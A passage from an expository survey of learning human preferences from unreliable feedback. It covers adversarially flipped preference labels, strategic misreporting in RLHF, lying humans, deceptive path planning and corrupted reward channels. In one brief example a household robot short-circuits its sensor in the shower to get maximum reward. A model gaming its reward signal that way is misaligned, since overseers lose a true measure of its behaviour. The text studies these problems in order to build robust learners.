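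The agent can do better by choosing its ranking carefully. Every point in a d-dimensional cube assigns a value to each item, and the d! possible rankings divide the cube into regions of equal size. If the agent acts on the centre of gravity of the region still consistent with the feedback, each mistake removes at least 1/e of that region's volume. The region for the true ranking always remains, so the agent makes at most about 2.2 ln(d!) mistakes, which is 32 for d = 10 and 793 for d = 100. If the loss per round is bounded by a constant, regret is therefore at most of order d log d. Oki and Sakaue also prove that no method can guarantee regret below order d for such menus.

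Suppose that up to C of the human's choices are wrong. Oki and Sakaue give an example with three items. If the items are drinks, the human might like tea best, then coffee, then cocoa.

| Day | On offer | Human takes | Comparison added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea, coffee | Tea | Tea above coffee |
| 2 | Coffee, cocoa | Cocoa, by mistake | Cocoa above coffee |
| 3 | Tea, coffee | Tea | None |
| 4 | Coffee, cocoa | Coffee | Coffee above cocoa |

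On the second day the agent can't detect the error, since a person could well like cocoa more than coffee. The error does no harm on the third day either, when the agent correctly expects tea. On the fourth day the comparisons form a cycle, with coffee above cocoa and cocoa above coffee. No ranking fits them all, so at least one choice must have been wrong. The agent can't tell which, so it throws away the whole list and starts again.

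Every restart requires at least one new wrong choice, so C wrong choices cause at most C restarts. Between restarts, the earlier limit on the agent's mistakes still applies, so its regret is of the order of (C + 1)d log d. With ten items and five wrong choices, the agent departs from the human's choice at most about 200 times, however long it continues. It doesn't need to know C, because it restarts only when it finds a cycle.

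This requires that the human never likes two options equally. Someone who likes coffee and cocoa equally might take each of them on different days, and the agent would treat that as an error every time. The budget also counts a slightly worse choice as a full error, whereas the bounds of Sakaue and colleagues depend on the total value the human loses. In the worst case, regret has to grow at least in proportion to C, but it is an open question whether each wrong choice has to add as much as d log d to the regret.

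### Training on wrong labels

A cycle in a human's preferences doesn't show that answers were corrupted if honest answers are noisy too. A Boltzmann-rational human who likes coffee slightly more than cocoa will often choose cocoa, so the agent expects cycles even when nobody interferes. Honest answers are usually noisy in training from human preferences, so agents need another way to limit the damage from corrupted answers.

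Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that acts in K rounds and after each gets one comparison between what it did and a fixed reference. An adversary sees the honest label first and may flip up to C labels in total. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features and the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, its regret is at most of the order of

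(d/κ)√K + (d/κ)C

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here κ is small if the human's choices respond only weakly to differences in reward. The bound adds the cost of the flips to the cost of ordinary noise. In 10,000 rounds the two are equal at about 100 flips, so an adversary who flips fewer than 1% of the labels doesn't change the order of magnitude.

Flips do more harm when the agent is cautious. Suppose the agent optimizes only the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. Ordinary noise then does about 3 times as much harm, but each flip does 10 times as much, so the number of flips needed to match the harm from noise falls from 100 to about 32. The adversary can concentrate on the few bad outcomes that determine the agent's objective.

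The agent achieves this bound by giving less weight to comparisons about things it knows little about. Without this weighting, if it has a hundred comparisons about carrying a tray across a rug and one about carrying it downstairs, a false label about the stairs would shift its estimate far more than a false label about the rug. The agent sets each weight before it sees the label. In experiments with four kinds of attack, weighting consistently reduced regret. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that treating every comparison as ideal can lead to more regret than necessary.

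Ni and Lai give their agent an upper limit on C. If nobody knows one, the agent has to guess how many errors to tolerate. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), which studies agents that learn from comparisons between pairs of options, finds that the regret guarantee holds if the true number of errors is below the tolerance, but that regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds T if it is above. With a tolerance of about √T, regret stays of the order of d√T, as it would with no adversary. The paper cites an earlier result that an agent with near-optimal regret under honest feedback can't also protect itself against many more errors than about √T.

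Developers of language models often train on a fixed collection of comparisons. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) let an adversary inspect the collection and change a fixed share of the labels. More data can't fully solve this, because the number of false labels grows with the collection. If people prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time and the adversary can change 10% of the labels, A's share can drop to 45% in a collection of any size.

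More data does help with a milder kind of corruption. An earlier analysis of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without first estimating a reward, showed that the model's shortfall shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues improve this bound to n^(−1/2), the usual rate without noise. Developers then need 100 times as many comparisons to cut the bound to a tenth, instead of 10,000 times as many.

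Some people give wrong labels on purpose to protect their privacy. For example, each person might flip their label with probability 0.25. If 60% prefer A, then 55% of the labels will favour A, and an agent that knows the rule can recover the 60%. But this correction doubles any other error. If an adversary changes 5% of the labels after randomisation, the agent's estimate falls to 50%, whereas changing 5% beforehand lowers it only to 55%. Zhou and colleagues prove that corruption after randomisation is the harder case in general.

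### Humans who are still finding out what they want

In the cases discussed so far, the human knows the goal, even when their answers are wrong. In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, the human learns the goal by trying options. Each round, the human asks for an option, the agent brings that option or another, and only the human experiences how good it was.

If a human knows what they want but sometimes asks for the wrong thing, an agent can help by bringing whatever they have requested most often. This strategy can fail forever when the human is still learning what they like. Suppose coffee is always worth 0.5, while a new tea is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the others. The human asks for whichever has been better on average so far. If the first cup of tea is worth 0, the human goes back to asking for coffee, and each request makes the agent more confident in bringing it. From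 then on, they lose an average of 0.3 a day compared with tea.

The agent can solve this by usually bringing the option requested most, while still bringing every option occasionally, less and less often but without ever stopping. If the human most often requests the option with the best average so far, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. In one experiment, the agent could either act or let the human act. It learned to try out options for the human, watch what the human chose, and then repeat the best choice.

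A human who learns badly alone can be easy to help. For example, a human might repeat an option after a good result and switch at random after a bad one. This human never settles on the best option, so without help their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But if each result is either good or bad, the agent can infer it from whether the human repeats or switches, and can then use the best known learning strategy as if it observed the rewards directly. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best human strategy achieved without help.

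How well the agent learns depends on how much the human's requests reveal. Chan and colleagues prove that for the agent to pick the best of N options with an error probability of at most f, the requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For 16 options and a 5% chance of error, that is 2.8 bits. Across 12 simulated strategies, the pair's regret tended to be lower when the first five requests carried more information (correlation −0.82).

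### When a learner reveals more than an expert

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) compares watching a learner with watching a noisy expert who already knows how the world works. In its example, one button on a machine usually delivers an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the machine delivers the wrong fruit. The agent tries to infer which fruit the human prefers.

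If ε is 0.5, both buttons are equally good, so an expert presses them at random and reveals no preference. A human who is still learning doesn't know the buttons are equal. After getting an apple, they tend to press the same button again if they like apples and switch if they like bananas. The agent learns the preference from this behaviour, even though the human has drawn the wrong conclusion about the buttons.

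For example, suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, β is 1, and the learner judges a button by its last result. After a press delivers the preferred fruit, the learner repeats it 73% of the time, whatever ε is. An expert chooses the better button 83% of the time when ε is 0.1, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.4. The expert is therefore more informative than the learner when the machine is reliable, but less informative when it is unreliable.

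A learner's behaviour can reveal differences between goals that an expert's cannot. Giles and Chan built a task with four possible goals that differ only by shaping, so an expert acts the same way under all of them. The agent's posterior did not change when it watched the expert. When the agent watched a learner with β = 5 over 500 attempts, it became almost certain of the true goal. The learner starts without knowing what its actions are worth and reacts to rewards as they arrive, so its early behaviour depends on when it receives them.

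In a grid world with 25 goals, where the agent knew the simulated human's learning method, the learner was more informative than the expert when β was 2 but less informative when β was 10. When the agent mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, the probability it gave the true goal was still barely above the initial 4% after 181 demonstrations. Getting the details of the learning method wrong did much less harm in most cases. Chan and colleagues similarly found that, in the assistive bandit, an agent that mistook learners for noisy experts usually did worse than no agent at all. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording their demonstrations.

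### What an agent can guarantee

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an agent is guaranteed to learn by only watching a human. They consider two kinds of human. A no-regret learner may learn in any way, as long as their average regret per round shrinks to zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses based on reward estimates that become accurate over time, but keeps making Boltzmann errors. The agent succeeds if its own average error shrinks to zero.

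| What the agent has to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational human would take each action | Impossible | Open |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Possible |

The answers are the same whether there is one state or many. With many states, the last row refers to the long-run value Q of each action. Errors also matter less in states the human rarely visits.

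The agent can find the best action for a human who is a no-regret learner just by copying what the human did last time. Its loss each day is then the human's loss from the day before. If no single loss exceeds 1, the agent's total loss is at most the human's total plus 1 for the first day, when it has nothing to copy. With several states, the agent copies the human's last action in the same state and may lose 1 extra for each state.

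The agent can't learn the full reward from a no-regret learner, because the learner need not show how much they value anything except the best action. Suppose someone drinks tea every day, and tea is worth 1 to them. They have no regret whether coffee is worth 0 or 1, and the agent sees the same behaviour in both cases. If it guesses that coffee is worth 0.5, it is wrong by 0.5 every day, and any other guess is further off in one of the two cases. More observation doesn't help, so the agent's total error grows in proportion to the number of days.

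A Boltzmann learner's mistakes are informative, as in Bayesian IRL. If β is 2 and the human chooses tea 70% of the time, coffee 20% and cocoa 10%, then tea is worth ln(0.7/0.2)/2 = 0.63 more than coffee, and coffee 0.35 more than cocoa. Early choices, made when the human's estimates were wrong, distort these shares less as choices accumulate. If the human's total estimation error over T rounds grows like √T, the agent's grows at nearly the same rate. The agent still has to know β, and because choices reveal only differences in reward, it has to fix the drinks' average value by convention.

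The open entries matter less than they seem to, at least when there is only one state, because an agent whose estimates are all within 0.1 of the truth loses at most 0.2 by choosing the option that looks best. But the proven bound gets much worse if the human hardly ever takes a particular action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a better method would avoid this.

The difference between the two humans matters when the options change. If the tea runs out, an agent that has watched the Boltzmann learner can infer that it should bring coffee rather than cocoa, while one that has watched someone drink only tea has to guess between the two.

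## Humans who work against the agent

A human who wants the agent to fail doesn't necessarily slow it down. If the agent knows that the human in the storeroom always lies, it can reverse each answer and still find the right object in four questions. The formula for random errors gives the same result. H(p) is the same for p and 1 − p, so someone who lies 90% of the time is as informative as someone who errs 10% of the time.

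If the agent knows only that the human either always lies or always tells the truth, there are now 32 possibilities, so it needs five questions if it asks only about the storeroom. It can first ask something it already knows, such as whether the storeroom contains any objects, to learn whether the human lies, and then ask four halving questions. Four questions are enough if the agent instead asks how the human would answer, as in "If I asked you whether the object is among the first eight, would you say yes?" An honest human says yes exactly when the object is among the first eight. A liar does the same, because he would answer the direct question falsely and must also lie about what that answer would be.

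Learning becomes impossible when the human can mix truth and lies without limit. A human who wants object 3 can answer every question as an honest human who wants object 9 would, so the agent can't tell them apart however many questions it asks. A human who can tell only a limited number of lies can't do this indefinitely. Learning time therefore depends on whether the agent knows a rule that connects the answers to the goal, and a hostile human may follow such a rule as strictly as a friendly one.

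### A goal and its opposite

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the same problem arises when the agent watches behaviour, even if the human isn't hostile. The paper describes a human as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the human's skills, biases and mistakes. The agent already knows the policy perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn from watching. It only has to work out which planner and reward produced the policy.

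Any reward could explain a person's behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how they choose. Suppose someone always takes tea rather than coffee. They may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and always choose the worse option, or want nothing and take tea regardless. All three explanations predict the behaviour perfectly.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a human's behavior can't distinguish a rational human with reward R from an anti-rational human with reward −R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward as its negative. The pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same policy as (p, R), and its program is barely longer because it needs only two extra minus signs.

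The explanation in which the human wants nothing is even harder to rule out. Its program contains little more than the policy, which every explanation has to reproduce. A realistic explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, experimenters have shifted the price people will pay for goods by first drawing their attention to the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include both the effect and how it varies between goods. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, and program lengths also depend on the programming language.

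In the Boltzmann model, too, a goal and its opposite can explain the same choices equally well if β can be negative. If tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, a human with β = 2 chooses tea 88% of the time. So does a human with β = −2 for whom tea is worth −1 and coffee 0. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the first explanation is 99 times as likely as the second. The ratio will still be 99 to 1 after the agent observes a million choices. The agent is probably right, but its confidence comes entirely from the prior.

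New tasks don't help either. Amin and colleagues could remove most of the ambiguity in a human's goal by designing the tasks, but they assumed that the human acts optimally. Without that assumption, a human who pursues a goal can't be distinguished in any task from one who works against the opposite goal.

If an agent can't tell a goal from its opposite, then for any policy it follows, even a compromise between the two, there is some reward under which it suffers at least half the worst possible regret. For example, suppose that either tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, or the reverse, and the agent brings tea with probability q and coffee otherwise. Its average loss is 1 − q if tea is the better drink and q if coffee is, and one of these is at least 1/2.

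To tell whether a human is rational or anti-rational, the agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about rewards or planners that it can't derive from observation. The storeroom question with a known answer relies on such an assumption. If the agent assumes that nobody wants to be burnt, and that a human is either always rational or always anti-rational, it can conclude that someone who avoids a hot stove is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

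In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The agent only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the human wants, and Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

Christiano argues that a better model of human behaviour doesn't by itself give a better model of the human's goal. With a perfect model of behaviour, the agent can copy the human, including the human's mistakes. To do better than the human, it has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predicting the behaviour accurately doesn't identify them. A simple model of errors is good enough for driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He expects a full account of human error to be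 about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour.

### Rewards that the agent can't trust

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees a reward in every state, but some of these rewards are false. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. A human who gives dishonest ratings could also produce false rewards, and the paper's results don't depend on what causes them.

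If any reward might be false in any way, the agent again can't guarantee less than half the worst possible regret. More surprisingly, it can do nearly as badly when corruption is rare. Suppose the agent can move freely among ten rooms and stay in any of them, the true rewards range from 0.1 to 1, and at most two rooms show a false reward. The agent visits every room and settles in the one that seems best. But that room's true reward may be 0.1, while the room that seemed worst has a true reward of 1. The agent then loses 0.9 in every round and never finds out.

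An agent that knows about the corruption can fail in the same way. Even if it treats the rewards it sees only as evidence about the true ones, it still ends up preferring some room, which may be one of the two. With n rooms, the loss per round can be as high as 1 − 1/n.

The agent can't correct the error because it sees each room's reward only while it is in that room. Learning becomes possible again if it can also find out about a room from elsewhere, for example by watching which rooms a human chooses or by asking for a careful evaluation. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each room in one of two ways:

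- from at least one place that it knows to be free of corruption
- from more than 2q places, when at most q places give false information.

For q = 2, five views of each room are enough, since at least three of them are true and agree. The proof's guarantee on learning time is very loose because the agent in the proof wanders at random. With ten rooms, four actions and an average journey of at most two steps between any two rooms, the guarantee is about two million steps.

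The same vote would work with several humans who share a goal, if at most q of them lie and more than 2q answer each question. It wouldn't help against a single hostile human, who can tell the same lie everywhere. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar concern about systematically irrational humans, and suggest that such cases need different assumptions.

### Hiding a goal while walking towards it

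A human who never answers a question can still mislead the agent by how they move. Suppose the human starts at (3, 0) on a grid and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Their goal is (0, 6), but the agent knows only that it is either (0, 6) or (6, 6), both nine steps from the start.

| What the human wants besides arriving | Path | Total steps | Steps before the goal shows |
|---|---|---|---|
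| To be understood | 3 left, 6 up, starting left | 9 | 0 |
| To take a shortest path, and to hide the goal if that costs nothing | 6 up, 3 left | 9 | 6 |
| To deceive | 6 up, 2 right, 5 left | 13 | 8 |

The pedagogic human steps left first, which reveals the goal because no shortest path to (6, 6) starts that way. Going straight up hides the goal for six steps, because those steps lie on shortest paths to both corners. The deceptive human walks towards the wrong corner and turns back at (5, 6), one step short of it. Hiding the goal for one more step adds two steps to the journey, one out and one back.

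Researchers who study deceptive path planning call the second tactic dissimulation (hiding the real goal) and the third simulation (showing a false one). The count of eight steps assumes that the agent expects the human to take a shortest path. Such an agent rules out the true goal, (0, 6), on the seventh step. On the ninth, when the human turns back, the agent finds that neither goal fits.

An agent that allows for mistakes avoids this dead end but takes longer to recognise the goal. Suppose each step gives the human a reward of −1, and the agent assumes a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1. Every step towards one corner and away from the other multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e², or about 7.4. After the two steps to the right, the agent gives the wrong corner a probability of 98%. The first two steps back only return the odds to even, and the true corner becomes more probable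 only on the 11th step, when it reaches 88%. An agent that instead allows for up to four wasted steps also can't be certain until the 11th step.

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure of how well a place lets people hide their goals. A place's worst-case distinctiveness is the largest number of steps someone on a shortest path can take before their goal becomes clear. The aim is to change the place so that this number falls. In the example, a wall directly above the starting square reduces it from 6 to 0, because every shortest path then has to begin with a step to the left or right. The journey to either corner still takes nine steps.

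A human who is willing to walk further can still hide the goal despite the wall. They can step right, go up six squares, step right again and turn back at (5, 6), which hides the goal for eight steps and adds four steps to the journey, as before. But they can no longer hide the goal without taking a longer path, since even one misleading step now adds two steps. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren et al. extend the measure to people who take longer paths than necessary, whether on purpose or through lack of skill.

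### Humans who want to sway the result

Many people who give false feedback want the agent to serve their own goals instead of someone else's, not to fail. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for an agent that learns from comparisons made by k people with different preferences. The agent is supposed to maximise their average reward, but each person may answer as if they had a different goal.

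Suppose five people compare answers from a language model. Four like detailed answers and one dislikes them equally strongly, so their weights on detail are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1. Nobody cares whether an answer contains a list. The agent has to choose between two answers:

| | Detail | List | Score if all five are honest | Score if the fifth person exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
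| Answer B | −1 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

With honest feedback, the average weight on detail is 0.6, and the agent chooses A. If the fifth person pretends to put a weight of 10 on lists, the average weight on lists rises from 0 to 2. The agent then chooses B, although B's true average value is −0.6. In the Bradley-Terry model, the agent judges the strength of a preference by how consistently someone chooses, so the fifth person can fake a weight of 10 just by picking the answer with a list practically every time two answers are otherwise alike.

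Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one dishonest person can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. They call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. None of the existing methods they examine is strategyproof.

In the worst case, any strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards people for lying, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of people giving feedback. This limit holds even with unlimited data. The proof turns the agent's problem into an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

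Suppose there are five people and the agent always follows the first. Option X is worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others. Option Y is worth 0.99 to that person and 1 to everyone else. The agent chooses X, even though its average value is 0.2 and Y's is 0.998. Always choosing between the same two options is no safer, because both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

This result covers every possible set of preferences and options. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the agent can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, and by accepting a small incentive to lie.

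1. Estimate each person's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across people instead of the average.
3. Choose the policy with the best guaranteed result, given the margins of error.

In the example, the median weights are 1 for detail and 0 for lists, however much the fifth person exaggerates. But the general guarantee doesn't cover this example, because its two features are tied together. When features are independent, only the sign of each median matters. Someone who wants more detail gains nothing by exaggerating, because their report is already positive, and pretending to want less could only move the median away from what they want. When features are tied together, the size of each median also matters, so a person near the middle may gain by shifting it.

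For d features and n comparisons per person, the most that anyone can gain by lying is of the order of κ√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Here κ is large when that person's comparisons cover the possible policies unevenly. The agent's average reward falls short of the best by at most the order of

√(d/k) + κ\*k√(d/n)

where κ\* measures only how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as more people take part, but the second grows. To halve both, the agent needs 4 times as many people and 64 times as many comparisons from each of them. Other researchers have proposed paying people in a way that rewards honesty, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many real applications.

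### How little trust is enough

Some mistakes are permanent, so an agent can't always find out by experiment whether a human's guidance is good. Suppose a machine has two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 every time, and the other breaks the machine, which ends all future reward. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't guarantee any reward on its own. If it can let a human who knows the machine and never breaks it make one move, it learns the right button immediately.

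Vanessa Kosoy has studied how much an agent must assume about such a human, whom she calls an advisor. In her *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has a list of possible goals and worlds that includes the correct ones, but it doesn't know which they are. In any round, it can let the human act instead. The human knows the true goal and how the world works, and is roughly Boltzmann-rational. This means that an action that loses an amount L must be at most exp(−βL) times as likely as the human's most likely action, where a lifetime of perfect reward is worth 1.

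For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1, a second gives nothing for one round, and a third is a trap that gives nothing forever. If the agent plans about 1,000 rounds ahead and β is 100, the trap can be at most e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the best action, so the human practically never takes it. But the second action loses only about 1/1,000 of the lifetime reward, so it can be 90% as likely as the best one. The human may therefore get little more than half the possible reward. The agent can do much better by letting the human act for a while, noting the most frequent action, and then repeating it.

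How often should the agent delegate? If it does so too rarely, it makes expensive mistakes of its own, and if it does so too often, it pays for the human's. Kosoy's agent delegates whenever every action available to it has an expected loss above a threshold. With a planning horizon of t rounds and a threshold of t^(−1/x)/β, the costs are roughly

- t × t^(−1/x)/β for the rounds in which the agent acts
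- t^(2/x) × 1/β for the rounds in which the human acts.

The two are equal when x = 3, where both equal t^(2/3)/β. The loss shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, provided that β grows faster than t^(2/3). A human who makes ordinary Boltzmann choices about the next round's reward meets this condition, because each round becomes a smaller share of the total and so their β, measured on the lifetime scale, grows in proportion to t.

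Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, assumes much less about the human. A "sane" human never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above some ε. They may do anything else the rest of the time. For example, if ε is 0.01, someone who deliberately wastes 98 rounds in 100 still qualifies, as long as they never destroy long-term value and act nearly optimally in the other two rounds.

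The agent uses this assumption to learn which actions are safe. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) analyses a version in which each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the human behaves. The agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the human might take that action in the same situation under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it lets the human act and learns from what they do.

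| | Roughly Boltzmann-rational human | Merely sane human |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the reward | The human | The agent |
| What the human must avoid | Worse actions, more strictly the more they lose | Traps |
| Regret over n rounds | n^(2/3) | n^(3/4) |
| Number of delegations | n^(2/3) | n^(1/4) |

The table leaves out constants. Over a million rounds, regret is on the order of 10,000 with the more rational human and 32,000 with the merely sane one. To cut average regret per round to a tenth, the agent needs 1,000 times as many rounds with the more rational human and 10,000 times as many with the merely sane one. It delegates far less often to the merely sane human, about 32 times in a million rounds.

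The constants are large, though. For 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and mistakes that are easy to recover from, the 2019 bound is uninformative unless the agent plans at least about 70 million rounds ahead, even if the bound's unspecified constant is only 1.

The comparison is also not quite fair, because the agent with the merely sane human sees the reward directly. All its hypotheses share the same reward function, so the human helps it avoid traps but doesn't teach it the goal. Kosoy's results therefore don't show that a sane human is enough for goal inference, since her proof assumes the more rational human when only the human sees the reward.

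Both versions also allow for "corrupt" states, in which the human is no longer a reliable guide, for example because someone has manipulated or replaced them. The guarantee holds only if the human avoids such states beforehand. In the inverse reinforcement learning version, the human must act as if the agent would do its worst from the moment of corruption, a requirement Kosoy considers much too strong. Before corruption, the human must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state.

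An agent that trusts the human to avoid traps has little protection if the human is hostile from the start, because a single delegated move is enough to enter a trap. Kosoy calls the assumption that humans avoid traps unrealistic even for well-meaning humans, who can't be expected to avoid every catastrophe. *New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the human could not have handled alone.

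## What it costs to misjudge how helpful the human is

Even an honest human can mislead an agent that wrongly expects to be taught. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of an agent watching a human cross a park. The agent knows that the pavement is fine to walk on but not whether the grass is. If the grass is off limits, every human keeps to the pavement. If it is fine, a literal human takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is fine.

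Suppose the agent starts by giving "the grass is fine" a probability of 50%, then sees n walks, all on the pavement. A literal agent lowers that probability to 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is 33% after one walk and first falls below 1% after seven, at 0.78%. A pedagogic agent needs only one walk to get below 1%, because it assumes that a teacher who could have used the grass would have done so.

| Human | Agent | Walks needed if the grass is off limits | Walks needed if the grass is fine |
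|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 7 | 2 on average |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 7 | 1 |
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1 | 1 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1 | 1 half the time, otherwise never |

A pedagogic agent that learns from a literal human can permanently rule out the true goal, whereas a literal agent that learns from a pedagogic human is only slow. For example, if the grass is fine to walk on but a literal human happens to take the pavement on the first day, the pedagogic agent gives the true goal a probability of zero, because it expects a human with that goal to demonstrate it by walking on the grass. Bayes' rule can't raise that probability later. When the human walks on the grass the next day, the agent must rule out the other goal too, so neither goal fits what it has seen.

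The agent can avoid this by allowing for humans who forget to teach. If it assumes that a human who could use the grass takes the pavement 5% of the time, its probability that the grass is fine is 4.8% after one pavement walk and 0.25% after two. It needs two pavement walks instead of one to bring that probability below 1%, and the first walk on the grass corrects any mistake. Until then, the agent is still overconfident. When the grass is fine, a literal human takes the pavement on both of the first two days a quarter of the time, and the agent then puts the probability that the grass is fine at 0.25% when it should be 20%.

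The size of the allowance matters too. Suppose the agent also assumes that humans walk on forbidden grass 5% of the time. Each grass walk then multiplies the odds that the grass is fine by 19, and each pavement walk divides them by 19. If a literal human takes both routes equally often, the odds keep rising and falling, and the agent never settles on the truth. If the agent assumes 1% instead, one walk of each kind raises the odds nearly fivefold, so the agent learns that the grass is fine.

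### Four pairs in order

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every cooperative game where the human and the agent share a payoff. Write U(H, A) for the average payoff of human H with agent A, and use L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

U(H_P, A_P) ≥ U(H_P, A_L) ≥ U(H_L, A_L) ≥ U(H_L, A_P)

The proof has one step for each inequality.

1. The pedagogic agent is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with the literal agent can't help.
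2. The pedagogic human is someone who does at least as well with the literal agent as the literal human does.
3. The literal agent is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with the pedagogic agent can't help.

Suppose crossing the grass in the park is worth 3 if it is allowed and −1 if it is off limits, while going round is worth 0. The agent has to choose after watching one walk. If that walk was on the pavement, the literal agent puts the chance that crossing is allowed at one in three, which is high enough for it to cross, while the pedagogic agent goes round.

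| | Literal agent | Pedagogic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

The literal agent has a worst-case payoff of 1, compared with 0.75 for the pedagogic agent, and the theorem guarantees that the literal agent's worst case is never lower. But in this park, mistaking a pedagogic human for a literal one reduces the payoff by 0.5, while the opposite mistake reduces it by only 0.25. This is consistent with the theorem, which ranks total payoffs rather than losses from misjudgment. A pair with a pedagogic human gets a higher total partly because the human teaches. If more than a third of humans were pedagogic, the pedagogic agent would do better on average in this park.

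The proof also assumes that each agent has an exact model of the human it expects. Real people who try to teach may not do it the way the model predicts.

### What happened with real teachers

Ho, Littman and colleagues had already collected suitable demonstrations in *Showing versus Doing*. They asked 60 people to move around a grid with a goal square worth 10 points and squares of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which makes eight possible goals. Every participant knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point. Half of them just played. The other half learned that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that they would also receive the points that person earned.

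The teaching group visited a greater variety of safe colours than the other group and went back over the same squares more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. The two groups earned about the same number of points from their own moves. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats every human as literal, learned the rewards more accurately from the teaching group.

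Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to a literal and a pedagogic agent and checked how often the goal each agent rated most probable was correct. The pedagogic agent used a model from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). In that model, the human earns the usual reward at each step plus a bonus proportional to how much the step raises a literal agent's probability for the true goal. The researchers had chosen the model's parameters so that its behavior would resemble these same demonstrations.

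With simulated humans who followed the models exactly, the pedagogic agent did better than the literal one at learning from a teacher, as the theorem requires. With real people, the order from most to least accurate was:

1. literal agent, teaching group
2. pedagogic agent, teaching group
3. literal agent, other group
4. pedagogic agent, other group.

The difference between the top two results was within the margin of error, but the literal agent was significantly more accurate with people who were trying to teach than the pedagogic agent was with people who weren't. So the literal agent did at least as well as the pedagogic agent whether or not people were trying to teach.

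Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were not really teaching. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of that group better than the literal model, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When they simulated a population in which only 70% of people taught, the pedagogic agent's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal agent's accuracy hardly changed.

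Another model assumes that each person makes each move pedagogically with probability α and literally otherwise. The best single α for the whole group was 0.5, and the pedagogic agent was still right 97% of the time with humans simulated this way. With a separate α for each person, it was right only 90% of the time, because people varied widely. Even α = 0.01 or 0.99 predicted people's moves far better than either pure model, so allowing slightly for the other style helps here too.

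This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pedagogic agent would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people depart from the pedagogic model in other ways, which nobody has identified, and that the literal agent is more robust to them.

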